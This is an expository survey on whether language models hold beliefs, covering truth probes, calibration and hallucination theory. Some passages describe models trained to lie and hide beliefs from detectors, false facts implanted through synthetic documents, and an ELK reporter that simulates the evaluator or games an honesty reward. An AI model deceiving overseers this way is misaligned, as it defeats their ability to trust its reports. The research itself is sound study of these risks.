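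The last condition, use, is that the model's output depends on what it marks as true or false. If researchers alter the network so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should give worse advice about what to carry in the rain. This is harder to test for belief than for grammar, because a model could use a true belief either to inform someone or to deceive them.

No single condition is enough to show that a model holds beliefs. Researchers can label only settled claims, and most settled truths are also things that informed people say. A representation of "true and commonly believed" would therefore pass most tests of accuracy. It could also pass a simple test of coherence, because the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't, always equals 1.

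### How a truth probe works

A probe is a small program that tries to read the marks from a network's internal activity. To build one, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each statement through the language model and record its activations, the long list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer. They usually take these at the end of the statement, where the network has had access to all of it. A simple probe turns the list $h$ into a probability:

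$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)}}.$$

The researchers adjust $\theta$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. $\theta$ defines a direction in the space of activations, and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns the statement. They then test the probe on topics it was not fitted to and on negated sentences.

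A probe is scored on how well it predicts the label a researcher gave a sentence, whereas a language model is scored on the next word. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. Likewise, a probe's accurate probabilities might not be the language model's own beliefs.

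Levinstein and Herrmann used Meta's LLaMA 30b to repeat an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, in which the probes were small neural networks. They first tested the probes on a subject left out of training, then on negated versions of statements about that subject, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Finally, they added the original statements and some negated sentences about the other subject to the training data. The ranges below cover three layers of LLaMA, and guessing would score about 50 percent.

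| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe unaffected by the word "not" would get roughly 18 percent of the negated scientific facts right, so these probes seem to have responded only partly to it. Whatever they detected matched truth in the first set of sentences but failed a very simple test of coherence.

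### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to avoid labels, since people can't label what they don't know. For each yes-or-no question they wrote out both answers and trained a probe to give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, with the loss

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from answering 50/50 every time. An answer of 60/40 has a loss of 0.16 and one of 99/1 has a loss of 0.0001, whichever answer is true, so the probe learns to be nearly certain about everything. The loss is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and the method can at best recover yes-or-no beliefs, not degrees of belief.

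Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the test questions. This didn't affect most of the models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

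This experiment is weak evidence that the model imitated the mistakes on the page despite having the right answer internally. Burns and colleagues found that a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect to the wrong answers, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the errors, may have lowered accuracy. The internal activity did hold information that the model did not use in its output.

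Levinstein and Herrmann then tried the method on LLaMA 30b with plain sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time, and the lowest possible score was 50 percent. At one layer, they assigned an average probability of 97 percent to sentences without a negation and 4 percent to sentences with one. They had learned to detect the negation, even though Levinstein and Herrmann, like Burns and colleagues, had adjusted the activations to hide it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that even when the adjustment works, the most prominent remaining difference between the paired sentences may be something other than knowledge.

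Later researchers fitted probes to statements and their negations together. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction separating true from false statements sometimes differs even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions, and they propose a probe that can sort statements into more than two classes.

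### Models that play a role

If a model has beliefs apart from its words, it should be possible to change the words without changing the beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this by having models play ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. A model playing Charles Darwin will say that the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once thought filled space, transmits light waves. The researchers compared such claims with false claims that the person would have rejected on the same topics.

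They fitted their probes to 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also presented each claim as the model's own statement, told the model that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often it still affirmed the claim. Another test used questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, another Meta model.

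| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training uses a written description of the character's outlook, along with the character's reflections on itself. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of training on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, in which the model also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. The last row covers different claims from the first two rows. Its shift was measured on falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities, and its other two figures cover a wider range of topics.

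After training on answers written in character, the model identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but its internal probe scores hardly changed. When challenged, it usually abandoned the character's false beliefs but defended 65 percent of the true claims that the character would also have accepted. Within each role, it also defended claims with high probe scores more often than claims with low ones. This is good evidence that the probe measured something other than what the model was about to say, and that what it measured was related to how the model behaved under pressure.

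Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. The results make it less plausible that the probes measure how likely a statement is in the current context, because scores for claims about the aether should then have risen sharply when the model played Darwin. But the probes could still be measuring what modern writers generally say, which doesn't depend on the role the model is playing. Claims about the aether are both false and rejected by modern writers, so the experiment can't show whether the probes track belief or what modern writers say.

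Models trained to hide a belief are a harder test for lie detectors. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models that say the opposite of what they believe, and checked the hidden beliefs by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. On ordinary models told to lie, four kinds of lie detector all worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or token probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

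### Facts implanted through training documents

Researchers can also change the text a model learns from without changing its role. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they use a language model to write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true. They then train a second model to predict these documents, much as in pretraining.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models absorb such claims, using tests like the ones Sturgeon and colleagues later adapted. Many implanted claims behaved much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic facts were brittle. The documents worked best when they agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. Realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the source had little effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find that models can learn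 to give more weight to credible sources, as a careful human reader would, but the effect was small.

Putting a false claim in the prompt is less effective than training a model on documents about it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents paired with the facts they assumed, so that it would learn to adopt whatever facts a prompt contained. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained model abandoned the claims when a user pushed back over several turns. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim resisted this pressure better.

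Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, wrote four matched sets of about 12,000 documents that differed mainly in why people use AI assistants. In one set the main motive was helping others, and in another it was exploiting them. The researchers trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on each set. They then applied a probe fitted to the original model using sentences about cities and Spanish translations, along with their negations. In each copy, the probe scored the claims from that copy's own documents as more true than the rival claims, and negating the claims changed the scores accordingly.

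The training also affected decisions that the documents did not describe. In one game, a player can send up to $10 to a partner, who may return some of it. The model trained on exploitative users was given a record of ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little. It sent an average of $0.08 when the partner was a person, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. A second model, OLMo, showed a smaller gap, sending $1.50 with the person and $3.50 with the device.

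These representations do fairly well on coherence, uniformity and use. But their content came from invented documents, and the four sets gave incompatible accounts of the same people. As in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia, nothing in the text depended on which account was correct. The result shows that a belief-like representation can follow what writers say even when the writers are wrong. It is no reason to deny that the models had beliefs, because someone who had read only those documents would probably have been misled too.

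A model's internal marks could differ from the words it is about to produce, or from what its training text generally asserts. The role-play results favour the first possibility, and the UnifiedQA result gives it some support. There is much less evidence for the second. Probes are accurate on cities, chemical elements and companies, but writers are mostly right about those subjects, so the marks could be tracking either the facts or what writers say. In the results on implanted claims, the marks changed with the text.

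A better test would use a false claim that most writers repeat but other training text contradicts, as a table of X-ray results would contradict the arthritis story. If a probe fitted only to uncontroversial facts marked the claim as false, it would be hard to explain the result by what people commonly say.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The same ambiguity arises when developers train a model to answer questions about what it has inferred. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly. The footage plays the same role as text does for a language model.

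The developers add a second part, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple scenes that people can label correctly. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the developers most need accurate answers.

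Predictable mistakes in the labels give the simulator a lower loss than the direct translator. Suppose people mislabel 5 scenes in 100 in a predictable way, and each reporter assigns 99 percent probability to its answer. The simulator's average log loss is 0.01 nats, while the direct translator's is 0.24, because it loses 4.6 nats on each mislabelled scene. If the labels are perfect, both average 0.01 nats, so log loss favours neither.

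The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one attempt to favor honest reporters over simulators, by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could get this reward without being honest by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible given the footage.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove theorems about this problem. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the system's own model of the world. They call a system robustly capable if it makes the best possible decisions however its circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training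 but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among robustly capable systems may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. They say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as the "Scientist AI" proposed by Bengio and colleagues.

The second theorem shows that a risk exists but not how likely it is. It also does not rule out methods that judge a system by more than its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using the system's internal activity as feedback. A truth probe uses that activity, but people still supply its labels, so a direction for "what a labeller would say" can fit those labels as well as a direction for truth does. Restricting the probe to a single direction helps only if the network represents truth more simply than it represents people's opinions.

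## Why base models are calibrated and still state falsehoods

Researchers can test whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy without looking inside it. Base models are well calibrated on short factual questions, so answers they give with 70 percent probability are right about 70 percent of the time. Nobody trains them to do this, because pretraining scores only the next token. They also make up birthdays and other details. Both the calibration and the made-up details follow from fitting a model to text with log loss.

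### The gain from correcting overconfidence

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70 percent on each of a large group of questions, but the text gives that answer for only 60 percent of them. Counting only whether the top answer appears, the model's average loss is 0.6 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.3), or 0.696 nats. Lowering every 70 percent to 60 percent would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training should find this correction because it is simple. The model only has to lower its confidence slightly across the whole group, without learning which answers are wrong.

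Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, express the same idea as a derivative. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Write $\hat p(A)$ for the total probability the model gives them, and $p(A)$ for how often they occur in the training distribution. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The expected loss becomes

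$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr),$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. Kalai and colleagues call the size of this slope $\delta$. In the example it is 0.7 − 0.6, or 0.1, and because the slope is positive, moving $s$ slightly below 1 lowers the loss. If training has reached a point where no small change helps, and the model is able to make this kind of change, $\delta$ must be zero.

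This is a weak form of calibration because it compares two totals at a single threshold. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would satisfy it, much as a forecaster who says "50 percent" every morning can be calibrated.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove a stronger result about semantic calibration. They group a model's possible responses by meaning, so "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count as one answer. The model's confidence is the total probability of the most likely meaning. A model is semantically calibrated if the most likely meaning is right 70 percent of the time on questions where its confidence is 70 percent, and likewise at every other level.

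They then consider every correction that depends only on the model's confidence, such as lowering it to 60 percent wherever it is 70 percent. A model is locally loss-optimal if no such correction reduces its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal.

To see why, take all the questions with confidence $c$, and let $a$ be the share of them on which the favourite answer is right. Multiplying the probability of that answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescaling changes the average loss by

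$$-a\tau + \ln\bigl(1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,c\bigr).$$

The slope of this curve at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and since the curve never bends downwards, no larger step helps either. The argument doesn't depend on how the responses are grouped, so the theorem would also hold if they were grouped by first letter.

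Nakkiran and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which would make real models locally loss-optimal. They cite a proof of a similar but weaker claim. Their assumption is much less demanding than assuming that the model has the lowest possible loss. It also suggests why image classifiers, which developers often train with log loss too, can be badly overconfident. Their developers care about the number of correct labels and often keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss and stop before it rises.

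### Why a model must anticipate its own answer

A language model produces one token at a time, so it can't lower its probability for an answer from 70 to 60 percent by changing a single number. Suppose that when asked for the capital of Australia, a model begins with "Canberra" 40 percent of the time, "It's" 40 percent and "Sydney" 20 percent. After "It's", it continues with "Canberra" 75 percent of the time and "Sydney" 25 percent. The responses that mean Canberra then have a total probability of 70 percent.

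Multiplying the probability of each of those responses by 9/14 and rescaling brings the total down to 60 percent. The probabilities of the three openings change from 40, 40 and 20 percent to about 34, 39 and 27 percent, and the probability of "Canberra" after "It's" falls from 75 to 66 percent. The right adjustment for each opening depends on how often it leads to Canberra. The model therefore needs an estimate of that frequency before it writes anything, but it doesn't need information about whether Canberra is the right answer.

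Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates needs only a small extra calculation at each token to make the correction. Without them, it can't identify which openings to adjust, and the miscalibration may survive training. They conclude that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict its own answer from the question alone. It can usually do this for a capital city but usually not for a long calculation, because it can't predict the result until it has written out the steps.

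### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models from four families with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, one at primary school level and one mostly at competition level, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the deliberately hard SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples. For every question, they drew 50 responses at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses meant Canberra, the confidence was 70 percent.

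Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a single word or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest. Accuracy and calibration error were unrelated, so the less accurate models were mostly less confident too.

Base models were not calibrated on school mathematics problems when they reasoned in writing before answering. The most common answer among a model's 50 responses was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others, so the model was underconfident. This is the majority-vote effect that Zhang and colleagues found in chess. Errors in reasoning scatter over many wrong answers, while correct attempts agree. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer at once, so the subject matter did not cause the underconfidence.

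In a more direct test of the explanation, the researchers took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained a small add-on for each to predict the model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. On the school mathematics problems, models whose answers were easy to predict had low calibration errors. The add-ons predicted poorly when models wrote out their reasoning, and when the smallest model answered in sentences. They never saw the correct answers, so one can predict whether a model will be calibrated without an answer key. The experiment covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all on one set of questions, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

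The prediction applies only to training with log loss. In one model family, calibration held up better after training to imitate good answers than after training on preferences.

Earlier evidence came mainly from multiple-choice questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The researchers labeled the possible answers with letters and measured the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such improvement with size when models answered in their own words. Larger models may be better calibrated on lettered questions partly because they handle the format better.

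When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last multiple-choice option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The change requires a model to judge whether each of the other options is right, rather than only compare them. The models did well when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, although the largest was overconfident near 0 and 100 percent. Judging their own answers was harder, and without worked examples the probability they gave to "True" usually stayed close to 50 percent.

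### What an answer key measures

In the theorem about local loss optimality, an answer is "right" if the text goes on to give it, but in the experiments it is right if it matches an answer key. The theorem therefore implies calibration against the key only if the key resembles the text that follows such questions in the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their theory strictly covers only the distribution a model was trained on. They suppose that pretraining text is varied enough for models to behave as if they had trained on ordinary question sets, and they name TruthfulQA as a case where this assumption should fail.

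On a set of questions like the one about knuckles, a base model that matched the text would answer with 60 percent confidence and get every question wrong when graded against a medical answer key.

A few questions about popular myths can go unnoticed in a larger test. Suppose 90 of 100 questions have reliable answers in the text, the other 10 are about popular myths, and the model has 60 percent confidence in each answer. It gets 54 of the 90 right and none of the 10, so its overall accuracy is 54 percent. Many evaluators would consider that 6-point gap small, and the overall figures don't show that the model was wrong about all 10 myths despite its 60 percent confidence.

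Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA too, which seems to contradict this account. But their prompts listed lettered options, as an exam does, and people who write exams mostly know the answers. A good text predictor should give a popular myth a lower probability on an exam than on a forum. Any worked examples in the prompts came from the same test and could have shown that popular beliefs were marked wrong. So the models may have had the facts and used them in a setting where writers would. The result doesn't show that they would give the same probabilities on another kind of page.

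Calibration against an answer key is therefore good evidence that a model tracks the world only where the text that follows such questions is reliable. It is reliable on many subjects, including capital cities, which writers seldom disagree about, and sums, which anyone can check. On contested or widely misunderstood subjects, a well-calibrated model might be tracking either the facts or what the people who write answer keys believe. Kadavath and colleagues describe their own true-or-false test as asking about accepted truth, "i.e. according to humans". Census tests avoid this problem because each answer is a fact about a particular person that no key-writer had to judge.

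A poor result is also hard to interpret. Dixon points to several possible causes besides bad probabilities, such as grouping the wordings badly, leaving some out, or trying to recover a state of the world that the wordings barely reveal.

### Why error-free text still produces errors

Even if we removed every false statement from the training text, a base model would still produce new ones. Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Perhaps its training text contained no date for his birthday, right or wrong.

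Their analysis relates writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them. Divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and suppose that the training distribution $p$ contains only valid texts. Now set a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the items are texts drawn from $p$, and half are errors picked at random from $E$. Any language model can take this test if we count its answer as "valid" whenever it gives a text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

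$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of Is-It-Valid items it gets wrong. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, is the miscalibration from the rescaling argument, with the threshold set at $1/|E|$.

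The proof is short. Let $A$ be the texts that the model accepts as valid. Its mistakes on the test are the real texts it rejects and the errors it accepts, so

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = p(\text{not } A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}.$$

The model gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$, so the second term is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The first term is within $\delta$ of the probability that the model generates a text it would reject. A rejected text is either an error or a valid text with probability at most $1/|E|$, and the rejected valid texts together have probability at most $|V|/|E|$. Adding these up gives the bound.

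A model can therefore avoid errors only if it can recognise them or is badly calibrated. The argument applies to any method of fitting a distribution to text, not only to predicting one word at a time.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, keeps the same bound and uses it to separate kinds of error. Spelling follows learnable patterns, so a base model rarely misspells words. It also rarely gets country capitals wrong, because they appear so often in the training data. Birthdays follow no pattern, and many appear only once or not at all, so the model gets them wrong more often.

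### The birthday example

If 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This prediction rests on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one statement at random from the training data, there is a 20 percent chance that it appeared only once, in which case a model trained on the rest would never have seen it. The next statement we collect has about the same chance of being about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. Most of the errors concern such people, while the model may well have memorised the birthdays that appeared once.

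Suppose a model has learned the right date for 80 percent of the questions it is asked and has no information about the rest. Suppose also that such questions are always answered with a date in the text. For an unfamiliar person, the best forecast gives each of 365 dates the same probability. If the model generates an answer from that forecast, it is wrong 364 times in 365, so false dates make up 19.9 percent of all its answers.

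The bound gives nearly the same figure. On the Is-It-Valid test, the model rejects every date for an unfamiliar person, including the correct one. It therefore misclassifies a fifth of the valid items and none of the errors, for an overall misclassification rate of 10 percent. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Since $\delta$ is zero, the error rate must be at least 2 × 10 percent minus 2/364, or 19.5 percent.

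Kalai and colleagues subtract a further allowance for chance in a finite sample, $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. If 20 percent of 100 million examples appear once, a calibrated model's error rate is at least 18.0 percent with 99 percent confidence. With one million examples, the lower bound falls to 7.7 percent. They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate barely above 20 percent, so for large samples the estimate is close to the best such a model can achieve.

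The model in this example gives 3 July a probability of 1/365, which is the right probability for someone with no information. The falsehood appears when a program picks one date from the distribution and prints it as a statement without the probability. The knuckle question is different because even a perfect forecast of the text includes the false answer. A perfect forecast of birthdays in error-free text would include only true dates, but nobody has enough text to learn it.

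The 20 percent figure applies only to facts that have to be learned one at a time. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977, which can't be worked out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala, who proved an earlier version of the bound in 2024, called such facts arbitrary and contrasted them with systematic facts, which follow from rules. For example, a model that has learned to multiply can get 59 × 61 right without having seen the answer.

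Models can also fail on systematic facts if they are poorly suited to the task, and the general bound covers this too. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the only clue is a "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence. On an equal mix of the two sentences, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word letter by letter, correctly answered "1".

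Using the framework of Kalai and Vempala, Das and Srivastava prove in *Innovation* (2026) that producing statements absent from its training text, which they call innovation, is enough to make a model err, whether or not it is calibrated. If at most one in a million of the unseen statements is a fact, then with 99 percent probability at least 99.99 percent of the model's new output, weighted by how often it appears, is false. More training data doesn't help as long as the model keeps innovating at the same rate.

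The theorem makes the strong assumption that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. This is reasonable for unfamiliar birthdays but not for arithmetic, where it would mean that 59 × 61 = 3,599 is no more likely to be true than 59 × 61 = 3,600 unless one of them appears in the text. A model could then never learn to multiply. The theorem therefore describes what happens when a model has nothing to generalise from.

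Das and Srivastava also point out that "fact" has an unusual meaning in this framework. A fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce, and any other statement is a hallucination. The claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis would count as a fact for a model trained on pages that make it. For ordinary text, the errors that the theorem predicts are in addition to the ones that writers make.

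### Avoiding errors by giving up the match to text

A program could answer some questions from a stored list, do arithmetic with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else, without ever stating a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues use this example to argue that such errors are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of their work for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain.

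Abstaining raises log loss. In the earlier example, a model has learned 80 percent of the dates it needs. The table compares three ways of handling the other 20 percent.

| Forecast for unfamiliar birthdays | False answers, share of all | Miscalibration δ | Loss per unfamiliar birthday (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 on each date | 19.9% | 0 | 5.90 |
| 99% on "I don't know", the rest spread over the dates | 0.2% | 0.198 | 10.51 |
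| 100% on the right date | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The second model makes almost no false statements, but its loss on these questions is nearly twice that of the first, because the text contains a date where the model predicted an admission of ignorance. Pretraining would push it back towards guessing. The third model has the lowest loss and no errors, but it needs information that the training text doesn't contain.

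Adding "I don't know" to the training text would help only partly. A model would learn to abstain about as often as writers do in similar contexts, but writers abstain based on what they know, not what the model knows. Written abstentions are also rare for facts like birthdays, because people who don't know someone's birthday rarely write that they don't.

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that has stopped hallucinating should be poorly calibrated. They mean calibration in the sense of $\delta$, a match between the model's output and the text. The second model in the table is poorly calibrated in this sense, but it could still be perfectly calibrated about whether its own answers are right. If someone asked how likely its best guess at an unfamiliar birthday was to be right, it could answer "1 in 365". A model can therefore stop matching the text and still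 give well-calibrated probabilities about the world. This doesn't show whether post-training produces such a model, and Kalai and colleagues attribute many of the errors that remain to benchmarks that reward guessing.

### Drift in long texts

The good results on short answers don't carry over to long passages. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's log loss on text that people wrote with the entropy of the text the model generates. This entropy is the log loss the model would average if its own probabilities were correct. A model is entropy calibrated if its log loss on human text equals this entropy.

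For the question about knuckles, a model that matches the 60/40 split has an entropy and a loss that both equal 0.673 nats. A model that gives "arthritis" 90 percent is overconfident, because its loss of 0.984 is higher than its entropy of 0.325. A model can pass the test without predicting well, as it would if it gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

Cao and colleagues gave base models from four families the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems, along with any writing prompt or problem. The models continued each text for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the passage went on. In the models' own text, the entropy per token kept rising, and high entropy tends to go with incoherent writing.

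During pretraining, a model predicts each word from text that a person wrote, but when it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier output, including any odd words. Log loss rewards matching the text distribution only after contexts that occur in the text, so it does little to train the model to continue from a mistake that no writer would have made. One strange word makes the next prediction less certain, which makes another strange word more likely.

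Cao and colleagues found that the gap between entropy and loss shrank slowly as models grew, roughly as model size to the power of −0.05 for stories and Wikipedia, and −0.3 for programs. At those rates, a model a hundred times larger would have a gap about a fifth smaller on stories and Wikipedia, and about three-quarters smaller on programs.

The proposed explanation again involves tokens seen only once. In a simple model of the problem, generation goes wrong when the language model produces a token that appeared once in training. If the $n$th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a token falls with the number of training tokens $m$ as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. For ordinary text $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the chance barely falls, because more text keeps bringing in new rare words. For the programs $\alpha$ was about 1.5, so the chance falls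 as $m^{-1/3}$. These predictions are close to the measured values, though three sets of text are too few to confirm the relationship.

Chat models still write long, coherent answers. Lowering the temperature and instruction tuning both reduce the entropy, but both raised the log loss on human text, and the largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off can be avoided in principle. Their procedure lowers the probability of any token likely to lead to an uncertain continuation, which removes the drift without raising the loss. However, it requires an accurate forecast, for every possible next token, of how uncertain the model will be later in the text, and they describe it as impractical to build.

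## How well token probabilities match outcomes outside text

Base models are well calibrated on questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?", but such questions can't show whether a model's probabilities track the facts or what people write. A perfect predictor of either would give "Canberra" nearly 100 percent, and a lower probability only reflects what the model failed to learn.

Other outcomes stay uncertain however much the forecaster knows. If 37 percent of the people who fit a description earn more than $50,000 a year, the best forecast for any one of them is 37 percent, however often writers mention high earners. A model that is always nearly certain would look calibrated on a quiz where it got nearly everything right, but its miscalibration would show in its forecasts of people's incomes.

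### US census records

Cruz and colleagues built their test from the American Community Survey, which contains answers from about 3.2 million people. Their program turns each record into a short list of facts. For the income question, the list has ten facts, including age, occupation, education and weekly working hours. The prompt also states that the person took part in a 2018 survey of US residents, to specify the population. The score is the normalized probability of the letter for the higher income. Models often give one letter a higher probability regardless of which answer it stands for, so the researchers also asked each question with the options swapped and averaged the two scores. In a separate run, they asked the model to state a probability between 0 and 1.

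The researchers tested eight base models, the instruction-tuned version of each, and GPT-4o mini, for which OpenAI offers no base version. All 17 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The income test covered 160,000 people. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression and a set of decision trees (XGBoost) to 1.5 million other records.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and the AUC, which measures ranking. An AUC of 0.86 means that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner 86 percent of the time, while guessing would give an AUC of 0.50.

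| Income question | ECE, letters | AUC, letters | ECE, stated | AUC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.79 | – | – |
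| XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.90 | – | – |

Most of the language models ranked people better than the logistic regression did, although the researchers had shown them no labelled census records. Their token probabilities therefore contain a good deal of information about who earns more, but they are poor estimates of the actual chances. In the test, 37 percent of people had the higher income, so forecasting 37 percent for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.37 × 0.63, or 0.233. With answer letters, three of the eight base models and five of the nine tuned models scored worse.

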